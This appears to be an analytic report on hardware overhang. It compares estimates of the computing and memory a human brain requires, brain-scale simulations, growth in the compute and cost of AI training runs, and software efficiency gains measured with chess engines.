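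He gave most weight to the mechanistic method, which suggests that 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s would be enough. He thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> would be enough, and put the probability that the task needs more than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10%. According to *comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, however, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers considers 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s an underestimate and expects such hardware to stay out of reach this century.

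The lowest figures are in Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with a human-like breadth of ability.) Byrnes imagines an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, after programmers have had a few years to make it efficient. He considers 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit for running it at human speed. He gives a 75% chance that a single gaming computer of January 2023, with Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, would be enough.

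| Estimate | What the computer has to reproduce | Operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | The function of brain tissue, scaled from the retina | 10<sup>14</sup> | 100 terabytes |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 3 | Groups of neurons and their connections | 10<sup>15</sup> | 50 terabytes |
| Level 4 | Individual neurons that send pulses | 10<sup>18</sup> | 8,000 terabytes |
| Level 5 | Electrical activity in each small part of a neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10,000 terabytes |
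| Level 7 | Amounts of proteins and other chemicals | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10 million terabytes |
| Level 10 | Single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> terabytes |
| Carlsmith | The brain's performance on tasks | 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> | no estimate |
| Byrnes | An efficient version of the brain's learning method | at most 10<sup>14</sup> | at most 0.1 terabytes |

### Why the estimates are so far apart

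Most of the range in the estimates comes from how much detail they assume a simulation of the brain needs. Nobody knows which level of detail is necessary, but the lowest levels are hardly relevant to AI. Byrnes compares simulating neurons to multiplying two numbers by having a laptop simulate a pocket calculator transistor by transistor, when the laptop could multiply them directly. In an update he adds the example of a 1990 video-game console that ran at three megahertz. Good emulators ran on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. A perfectly faithful one played the same games but took about a hundred times as much computing, and its programmer struggled to run it in real time on a three-gigahertz computer.

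Even estimates based on synapse counts can differ a millionfold. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4 estimate assumes 10<sup>15</sup> connections, 1,000 updates per second for each connection and 10 FLOP per update, which gives 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. (Their table gives 10<sup>18</sup>, apparently by mistake.) The low end of Carlsmith's range assumes 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and counts only the pulses that arrive, on average one every ten seconds at each synapse, with one FLOP per pulse, which gives 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10 in the number of synapses, 10,000 in the rate of events at each synapse and 10 in the FLOP per event.

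The memory estimates differ because they measure different things. Moravec's one byte stores the strength of a synapse but not which two neurons it connects, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom allow four bytes for the connection and four for its state. Byrnes instead estimates how much a person knows. He supposes that GPT-3, compressed to 100 gigabytes, holds 100 times as much knowledge of language and facts as a person, and that such knowledge takes up a tenth of the cortex. The whole cortex would then hold 10 gigabytes. In 2024 he raised this to 100 gigabytes because of people such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised thousands of books. Sandberg and Bostrom's survey includes an even lower figure by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who inferred from memory experiments that people retain about two bits per second while awake, or less than 200 megabytes over a lifetime.

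Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI and the brain, objected to Byrnes's estimates of both computing and memory. He argued that a graphics card reaches 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers, whereas the brain's connections are sparse. A program imitating them would have to fill the tables with zeros and would need about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. He also argued that compressed knowledge takes more computing to use, so the brain may need far more synapses than it would take just to store its information. Byrnes disagreed because he estimated that GPT-3 needs no more FLOP per "thought" than the brain's language areas do. But his revised upper limit of 100 gigabytes is four times the memory of an RTX 4090, so the claim about a single gaming computer now holds only if the true figure is well below that limit.

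Any forecast of an overhang depends heavily on which estimate of the brain's capacity it uses. LineShine could run 22,000 brains by Moravec's estimate of speed but only 130 by his estimate of memory. It has room for one brain at Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4, and at level 5 it is about 4,500 times too slow to run even one.

### Brain-scale simulations

Some groups used supercomputers to simulate neurons. In the most famous attempt, reported in the 2009 paper *The Cat Is Out of the Bag*, Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues at IBM simulated 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex has. They used a Blue Gene/P machine with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory, and each simulated second took several hundred seconds to run.

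The simulation used all of the computer's memory, at about 16 bytes per synapse. The IBM team projected from this that simulating a human cortex in real time would take about four petabytes of memory and at least one exaFLOP/s, which they expected supercomputers to reach by about 2019. The projection was correct to within about three years. Fugaku had five petabytes of memory in 2020, and Frontier passed one exaFLOP/s in 2022.

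In 2013 a Japanese and German team simulated 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on the K computer in Kobe, using 82,944 processors and about one petabyte of memory. That is about 2% of a human brain's neurons and 10% of Moravec's figure for its synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes, 2,400 times longer than in a brain. Like the IBM team, the researchers expected exaFLOP/s machines to be large enough to simulate a whole brain.

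Measured by number of neurons, computers have now reached the brain's estimated capacity. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) mention an earlier simulation on 14,012 GPUs that had 47.8 trillion synapses and 86 billion neurons, the usual estimate for a human brain. Their own simulation has the same number of neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes, with 11.2 million cores and about 10.6 petabytes of memory.

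The simulation performed 24.4 petaFLOP/s, about 1% of those nodes' theoretical maximum. Neurons send many short messages at irregular times, averaging 357 bytes each, whereas the network works best with packets of several thousand bytes. Memory is also limited, since 12 bytes per synapse would fill all the HBM in those nodes. The program therefore recalculates connections whenever it needs them instead of storing every synapse. It does this with a pseudo-random procedure that always gives the same result from the same starting number. Carlsmith notes that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich had to do much the same in an early brain-sized simulation, because he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses.

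### Why simulated neurons did not produce intelligence

*CerebroSim* takes the broad layout of the brain from medical scans, but scans don't show individual synapses, so the program fills in synapses that it can regenerate from a random number. These contain nothing learned, whereas the strengths of a person's synapses reflect years of experience and can't be reproduced by a formula. The result resembles a very large neural network before training, with the right number of parts but without the values that would make it useful.

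Nobody can yet supply those values. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found complete maps of an adult brain's synapses only for small animals such as a roundworm and the fruit fly. The largest human sample is about one cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, so modellers also lack measurements of how the cells behave. Zanichelli and colleagues call the human-scale simulations feasibility tests and reserve "emulation" for a model that produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original.

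Results for the fruit fly suggest that data matter more than processing speed. With a map of the fly's connections, fairly simple models correctly predicted what circuits for feeding and grooming do. No such map exists yet for the whole mouse brain, but simulating one would need only about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A single modern AI chip is fast enough for that, and a server with eight of them has enough memory, although the connections between chips might slow the simulation down.

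For a simulated brain to start out random and learn as a child does, researchers would first need to know the rules by which synapses change, and most models leave out much of the relevant chemistry. The brain would also need a real or simulated body to learn through. On the K computer, simulating one year of experience would have taken 2,400 years.

Emulation thus comes close to the situation in Shulman and Sandberg's talk, in which the hardware is available before the knowledge needed to use it. If somebody produced a complete and accurate map of a mouse brain tomorrow, existing AI chips could probably run a great many copies of it. The requirements for a human brain are too uncertain to say whether the same is true.

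### When machines passed Moravec's marks

By TOP500's measure, which is only roughly comparable with Moravec's, these machines were the first on the list to reach each of his successive estimates:

- ASCI Red passed 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, his figure from the 1970s, by June 1997.
- The Earth Simulator passed 10<sup>13</sup>, his figure from the 1980s, in June 2002.
- BlueGene/L passed 10<sup>14</sup>, the figure in his 1998 paper, in June 2005, when it reached 137 teraFLOP/s.

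Supercomputers reached the estimated 100 terabytes of memory a little later. BlueGene/L had far less, and the first machines with that much, such as Ranger at the University of Texas, appeared in 2008. Moravec's forecast for supercomputers, ten years from 1998, was therefore almost exactly right.

His forecast for home computers has come true for processing speed but not for memory. The RTX 4090 does 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s and cost $1,599 when it went on sale in 2022, which is under $900 in 1998 money, though that excludes the rest of the computer. But 100 terabytes of DDR5 memory would cost about $1.4 million at recent retail prices and would have cost about $280,000 a year earlier. Unless the brain's knowledge takes up much less space than estimates based on its synapses, a $1,000 computer that matches the brain is still a long way off.

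Sandberg and Bostrom's predicted dates were less consistently accurate. Extrapolating from supercomputers, they expected 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s in 2019, three years before Frontier reached that speed. Extrapolating from ordinary computers, they expected 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s to cost $1 million in 2023, but by then a single $30,000 chip could reach that speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

No human-level AI appeared in 2005 or 2008. The usual explanation is that the software was missing, and Wlodzislaw Duch had warned in his comment on the 1998 paper that speed alone would not be enough. For systems that learn, however, part of the missing software depended on hardware.

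### Enough to run, but not to train

Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, was the world's fastest computer in June 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom put its speed at 1.026 petaFLOP/s and its price at about $100 million. That speed is about ten times Moravec's estimate for a brain and matches the 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s that Carlsmith considers probably enough to match one. If either estimate is right, Roadrunner could have run at least one human-level AI in 2008, provided it had enough memory.

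Training is another matter. OpenAI has not published how much computing it used for GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023, but Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s that takes

(2 × 10<sup>25</sup>) / 10<sup>15</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds,

or about 630 years at full speed. If someone had handed the finished design of GPT-4 and all its training data to the owners of Roadrunner, they still couldn't have produced the model. Frontier, 14 years later, was the first leader of the TOP500 list that could have done it in under a year, in about seven months. (AI clusters got there sooner than this comparison suggests, because they train with shorter numbers.)

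By Moravec's estimate, computers became fast enough to run a human-level system 17 years before a leading supercomputer could have trained even GPT-4 in a year, and GPT-4 was not at human level in every respect. Moravec foresaw that training a system would need more hardware than running it. He imagined factories where supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, would train programs for the robots to copy. But even a machine running at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, 1,000 times his estimate for the brain, would need more than six years to train GPT-4.

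Dates at which computers "match the brain" are therefore poor forecasts of when AI will arrive, but they help predict how abruptly its use could spread, because the hardware to run an advanced AI will have existed for years by the time anyone has enough hardware to train one.

Human beings seem to learn with much less computing than GPT-4 needed. A brain that does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s uses about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in its first 20 years, a thirtieth of what GPT-4's training used. Roadrunner could have done that much computing in 20 years, or in two if Moravec's lower figure is right. Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn to be a competent engineer takes about 20 times the computing of one year of that engineer's work, whereas an extrapolation from language models puts the ratio at several hundred million. Evolution may have done part of a child's training in advance,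 so these figures may understate the computing that human learning required. If an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person exists and somebody finds it, the hardware to train human-level AI, and not only to run it, may already have been available for a decade or more.

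## How have the computing and the money spent on training AI changed?

Most developers of leading models do not publish how many FLOP they used in training, so nearly all such figures, including the 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4, are outsiders' estimates.

### How to estimate the FLOP in a training run

The usual methods go back to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis that most people call "AI and Compute". One method counts the operations in the program. Training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so

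training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only those parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Using the total number of parameters would overstate this by a factor of 18.

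The other method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation,

where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. OpenAI compared the two methods on AlexNet, the image-recognition network from the University of Toronto that persuaded many researchers in 2012 to train on GPUs. AlexNet's makers had used two gaming cards, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, for five to six days. At a utilisation of one third, that makes 5.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. Counting the operations gives 4.9 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

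Agreement is rarely that close. OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three, even though it had published papers to work from. For a closed model, estimators often have to guess the number of chips or the length of the training run from press reports and remarks by the developer's staff.

### From FLOP to dollars

To find the cost of a run, divide the FLOP by what one chip does in an hour:

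chip-hours = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600).

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and 40% is a realistic utilisation for a large run (Meta reached 41% on 16,384 chips). For a run the size of GPT-4's,

(2 × 10<sup>25</sup>) / (989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 14 million chip-hours,

or 20,000 chips for 29 days.

The price per chip-hour depends on when and how the developer rents. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At $4.50 the run costs $63 million. On-demand customers pay extra for the option to leave at any time. The data company Silicon Data put the H100 at just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and nearly $3 in August, according to World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*.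 At those prices the same run costs about $28 million and $42 million respectively.

Sources differ on how much chip rents have risen this year. Two October reports use the same data, from a firm called Ornn, but Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts the rise in H100 rents since January at 35%, while the Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) puts it at 54%. The Russian article's figures for five kinds of chip range from 9% to 143%. Asianet Newsable gives the same range for the amount by which rents exceed what they would have been if chips had lost value steadily over six years, so one of the two articles has probably mixed up the measures. Both report that renting a four-year-old chip costs more now than it did at the start of the year.

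A developer that owns its chips has a different cost, because it still has them when the run ends. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, therefore charge a run only for the value that the hardware loses while it lasts. They assume that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones appear, and use the approximation

amortised cost ≈ cost per chip × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32,

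where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The cost per chip includes its share of the server and the network, which roughly doubles it. A $30,000 H100 becomes about $60,500, and 14 million chip-hours then cost about $31 million, plus a few per cent for electricity. Buying all 20,000 chips with their servers and network would take $1.2 billion.

For GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on older chips, Cottier and colleagues estimate an amortised cost of $40 million and a purchase price for the chips of $800 million. The amortised cost is a better measure of what the training consumed, but the purchase price is closer to what a newcomer would have had to raise before starting.

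The depreciation assumption fits the years that Cottier and colleagues studied better than it fits 2026. If old chips hold their value, the formula gives a training cost near zero, even though the owner gives up the rent that other customers would have paid. In a shortage, rent is therefore the better measure of cost, even for developers that own their hardware.

### Fivefold every year

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some of the largest training runs of their time. The last two columns convert each estimate into H100 time at 40% utilisation and the cost of that time at $3 an hour. These costs are for the same number of FLOP at today's prices, so they differ from what the developers paid.

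| Model | Published | Training FLOP | H100 time | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 20 minutes | $1 |
| GNMT, Google's translation system | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 4,600 hours | $14,000 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 218,000 hours | $650,000 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.8 million hours | $5.3 million |
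| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 15 million hours | $44 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 35 million hours | $105 million |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147 million hours | $440 million |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 246 million hours | $740 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 351 million hours | $1.05 billion |

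OpenAI's analysis was the first to draw wide attention to the growth in computing used to train AI. It estimated that this computing doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, compared with about every two years from 1959 to 2012. Its best-known figure was a 300,000-fold increase between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google's DeepMind presented in October 2017.

The 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero depends on what one counts as training. It implies about 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, but Epoch AI's table now lists 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup>, only 1,400 times AlexNet's figure. The difference seems to be whether the total includes the 29 million games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Before every move in those games, it ran its network about 1,600 times to look ahead. DeepMind then used positions from the games to correct the network's parameters,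 in 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. The corrections alone took roughly 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, and playing the games took hundreds of times as much. For most purposes the games belong in the total, since the network would have had nothing to learn from without them.

Later data made the growth look slower. In Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and his co-authors examined about ten times as many systems and found a doubling time closer to six months. Many forecasts at the time still relied on the figure of 3.4 months. Training compute grows more than elevenfold a year if it doubles every 3.4 months, but fourfold if it doubles every six, so after five years the two forecasts differ by a factor of nearly 200.

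Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* currently estimates that the computing used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a range of four to six times a year. For all notable models since 2010, the headline rate is 4.4 times a year, while the regression below it gives 4.7. The difference is too small to affect any argument about an overhang.

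A larger problem is that Epoch AI's table ends in September 2025, and the leading closed models of 2026 have no published estimates. In July 2026 the largest known training run was still Grok 4's. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by November, but nobody outside the companies can check that, so a forecaster who uses that growth rate for 2026 is extrapolating.

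The largest models are not always the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Over nearly the same period, the record for training compute rose 24-fold. The fivefold growth rate describes that record, and the training compute of the average leading model grew much more slowly.

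### Where the growth came from

Better chips account for only a small part of this growth. Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, which means a doubling every 1.7 years. Estimates for earlier periods are lower, at about 30% to 40% a year. (The two-year doubling in the delay model is between the two.)

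According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures apply to buyers of new chips, but someone who rented the same H100 throughout 2026 got considerably less computing per dollar in the autumn than in January.

The growth in spending follows from a division:

growth in spending = growth in compute / growth in FLOP per dollar.

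If training compute grows four to five times a year and FLOP per dollar grows 1.3 times, spending on a training run must grow 3.1 to 3.8 times a year, or 2.7 to 3.4 times with the newer FLOP-per-dollar figure of 1.49. Epoch AI's own estimate of spending growth is 3.5 times a year. Measured in doublings, about a quarter of the growth in training compute since 2023 has come from better price-performance, and nearly all the rest has come from higher spending.

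Longer runs don't reduce this bill, because a developer pays for chip-hours whether it uses many chips briefly or fewer chips for longer. But they do reduce the number of chips that it needs to have at one time. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. The cost of the hardware in a run then has to grow by only

5 / (1.49 × 1.4) ≈ 2.4 times a year.

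That is close to the 2.5 times a year that Cottier and colleagues found for the purchase price of training hardware.

Developers can't lengthen their training runs indefinitely. A developer that waits a few months can use better chips and algorithms, so beyond a certain run length it would do better to start later. Epoch AI puts this limit at about nine months and expects the largest runs to reach it around 2027, though that could happen in any year from 2025 to 2029. After that, compute per run would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster.

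Training compute has also grown faster than the speed of the leading AI clusters, which became 2.5 times as fast each year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Together with a 1.4-fold annual increase in the length of runs, that explains growth of 3.5 times a year in compute per run. This leaves a factor of about 1.4 unexplained if training compute grew fivefold a year, but only about 1.14 if it grew fourfold. Developers may have increased utilisation, or given a single run a larger share of the best cluster, which would mean that they were using up spare capacity for training.

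### What the bills have come to

Cottier and colleagues measured spending directly for 41 models that were among the ten largest when they came out. They found that the amortised cost of hardware and energy grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. When they priced the same kind of runs at historical cloud rents, costs were on average twice as high but grew at a similar rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year.

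Growth of 2.4 times a year in cost seems too slow to explain the observed growth in compute. Combined with Cottier and colleagues' figure of 38% a year for the improvement in chips, it would produce only 3.3 times as much compute each year. Part of the explanation is that the 38% refers to 32-bit arithmetic, whereas developers were moving to 16-bit, which gave them a large extra gain. Another part is that Google doesn't sell its chips, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost. Excluding the models trained on those chips raises the growth in cost to about three times a year.

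Cottier and colleagues extended the trend from GPT-4's $40 million and expected the first billion-dollar run by the start of 2027. Epoch AI's figure of about $500 million for Grok 4 provides a rough check on this trend. Costs growing 2.4 times a year from GPT-4 would have reached $310 million by July 2025, and costs growing 3.5 times a year would have reached $740 million, so Grok 4 falls in between. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected much faster growth, saying in an April 2024 interview that he thought single runs would cost close to a billion dollars that year and up to ten billion within the following two years. No public estimate for a model trained in 2024 comes near a billion dollars.

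Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of developing four models. Staff, including their shares in the company, accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost, hardware for 47% to 64%, and energy for 2% to 6%. Energy can still limit development despite its small share of the cost, because a developer can't run the chips without enough electricity at one site.

### Experiments and the final run

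All the FLOP figures so far are for the final run, which produces the finished model. Before it, developers train many smaller models to find out which designs and data work best, and some of their larger attempts fail. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a model's whole development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run. They put the total hardware cost of developing GPT-4 at $90 million, a little over twice the cost of the final run.

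That range comes mainly from models of 2020 to 2022, and it now looks too low for a large laboratory. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and about $9 billion in 2025. The largest model OpenAI was preparing in 2024 was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI gives inconsistent figures for its cost, with $200 million for the main part of the training in one passage and slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million in a footnote. Even at $500 million, the final run would have taken a tenth of the year's research computing. OpenAI also trained other models in 2024, so the ratio for a single model is smaller than ten to one. But Epoch AI concludes that most of OpenAI's computing that year went to experiments, not final runs or serving users.

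Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the total computing that OpenAI used at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years. In 2025 about half of OpenAI's computing went to research and training and half to running models for customers.

The size of the record training run is a poor measure of how much hardware AI development uses, because a laboratory can double its experiments without changing *C*, the FLOP in the largest run so far. This matters for an overhang in the training sense because chips now used for experiments could be used for one very large run next month, if they are close enough together and the laboratory is willing to stop its other work.

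### Why GPT-5 needed less than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each new number in the GPT series. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to follow that pattern. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier.

The explanation is how developers now divide up training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Post-training then adapts it to the work people want from it. An increasingly important form of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and a scoring program rewards successful attempts. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training, according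 to Epoch AI.

From about September 2024, new methods made reinforcement learning far more productive and led to "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, the developer spends $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, and still spends $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough figure, based on limited data and different for every benchmark.

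Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the same post-training to GPT-4.5, which could have produced a better model still. Reinforcement learning on a larger model is slower and takes more computing, because the model has to generate every attempt in full. OpenAI would also have needed more experiments and more good practice tasks than it had. Anthropic's smaller models were doing better at programming, and Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI saw this weakness in GPT-4.5 as "a big disaster". A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that influenced OpenAI.

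All this is inferred from outside OpenAI, but it fits the other evidence better than the claim that larger runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. OpenAI was buying more computing than ever, and other companies were still training larger models. Epoch AI also argued that the saving in compute would be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would reach the same level in eight months, and any further growth would noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but no estimate of its training compute has been published, so the prediction remains untested.

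Reinforcement learning also weakens the distinction between hardware for training and hardware for running a model. Most of the computing goes into the model's attempts, as it did into AlphaGo Zero's games, and making an attempt only requires running the model. Separate machines can make attempts with little contact between them. They need regular parameter updates, but far less often than chips in pre-training exchange results. Hardware too scattered to be useful for pre-training can therefore contribute to this part of training.

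### Did developers draw on hardware that was already there?

In 2012, AI developers could have used far more computing than they did. AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards that had sold for about $500 each. Titan, the supercomputer that led the TOP500 list that November, ran at 17.6 petaFLOP/s. At that speed, it would have completed AlexNet's training in 27 seconds and that of GNMT, a model from 2016, in just over four days. In raw speed, one 2012 machine was already enough for the next four years of growth in training computation, which is an overhang in the training sense.

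But researchers did not yet know how to use this reserve of hardware. OpenAI's analysis divides the period by how many chips they could use to train one network. Before 2012, few used GPUs. Until 2014, most results came from one to eight GPUs, because software for using more was uncommon. From then until 2016, most came from 10 to 100, because larger numbers brought too little benefit. Very large batches and methods that train many networks at once then raised the limit again. People wrote the software needed to use the reserve in steps over about five years, so training compute grew very fast but never jumped ten-thousandfold at once.

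Spending on training also had room to grow. In 2018 OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on computer hardware. It added that most of the computing for neural networks went to inference, so companies could switch much larger numbers of chips to training if they had a reason to. Jones made a similar argument two years later, after GPT-3. Spending then grew, as both had argued it could.

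From AlexNet to GPT-4, the cost of the hardware used in a leading training run rose from about $1,000 to $800 million, an 800,000-fold increase in ten and a half years. The true factor is somewhat smaller, because the $1,000 leaves out the rest of AlexNet's computer. Training compute rose 45-million-fold, so more than three-quarters of the growth, counted in doublings, came from buying more hardware. This growth in spending cannot be repeated, because another 800,000-fold increase would bring the hardware for one run to $640 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output.

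Since GPT-4, developers have depended mainly on chips that manufacturers had yet to make. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since then. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than that by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI notes that most AI computing power is probably still outside the leading laboratories, so they can keep doing this for a few years. Once they have most of it, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production. Most of the chips they would take over are already in use for other work, whereas training AlexNet would have taken only minutes of Titan's time.

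Grok 4 is the clearest case of a developer using hardware as soon as it arrived. Its training took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which 200,000 H100s could perform in about 73 days at 40% utilisation. xAI's Colossus had that many chips a few months before the release. OpenAI's total computing more than quadrupled in the same year, 2025, but GPT-5's training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, so the gap between the company's largest known run and the largest it could have attempted widened. OpenAI was using those chips for experiments and customers, and Epoch AI commented at the time that training compute "could come back with a vengeance".

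## How far has better software reduced the computing that AI needs?

Records of training compute count FLOP but don't measure how efficiently algorithms use them. Better algorithms can achieve the same result with fewer training FLOP and a lower *h*, the computing power one copy needs to run. These savings are hard to measure because programs, tasks and computers all change at the same time. They are easiest to measure in chess, where the rules have stayed the same and every player, human or machine, can have a rating.

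### Chess programs on old and new computers

Hippke's experiment found that Stockfish 8, a modern chess program, could have played at champion level on a 1994 desktop computer. Its Elo rating was about 3,400 at a modern computer's speed and fell to 2,850, Kasparov's level, when Hippke cut the available computing about 1,500-fold. *Measuring hardware overhang* concludes that modern software was equivalent to at most two to three orders of magnitude more computing, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The advantage shrinks on very slow machines because no program can do much with so few operations. Hippke also let Stockfish use one gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486, according to a reply under *Measuring hardware overhang*.

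Neural-network programs perform less well on old machines. Leela Chess Zero reached about 3,000 Elo on a 1990s Pentium processor, but Stockfish 8 needed half as much computing to reach the same rating.

A year later, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) revised the date of the hardware Stockfish needs to play at Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. Hippke had first estimated the speed of old computers from general benchmarks, and now looked up how many chess positions per second Stockfish examines on them. Home computers running the programs of their own time reached Kasparov's level around 2006, so the gap is about ten years, down from the 15 or so implied by the first version.

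However, the new date of 1997 doesn't seem to follow from the new measurements. In Hippke's results, Stockfish 8 reaches 2,850 Elo with roughly 83,000 positions per move. The players in the 1997 match had about three minutes per move, so a computer would need to examine only about 460 positions per second, and Hippke lists a 386 processor from 1989 at 1,000 positions per second. The measurements give a date of 1997 only if the computer thinks for about one second per move. The gap may therefore be wider than ten years, although ratings from games between programs may not carry over exactly to games against people.

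These tests run new software on old hardware. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers* (2021), Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a study that also ran old software on new hardware. Programmers usually design a program for the machines of its time, and he wanted to separate absolute improvements in software from this adaptation to bigger computers. Running a new program on an old computer mainly measures the absolute improvement, while running an old program on a new computer measures the improvement and the adaptation together. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new program might need only 1% of the old hardware to beat the old program, while the old one might need 10,000 times the new hardware to compete. Software would then have become 100 times as efficient when tested on the old computer, but 10,000 times as efficient when tested on the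 new one.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reports Hippke's attempt at the reverse test. Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish, so the result could not show how much weaker it was. Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish and found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, released eight years later. Good home processors became about eight times as fast at running the program over the same period, so software contributed five doublings and hardware three. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke only assumed that longer ones would give a similar result.

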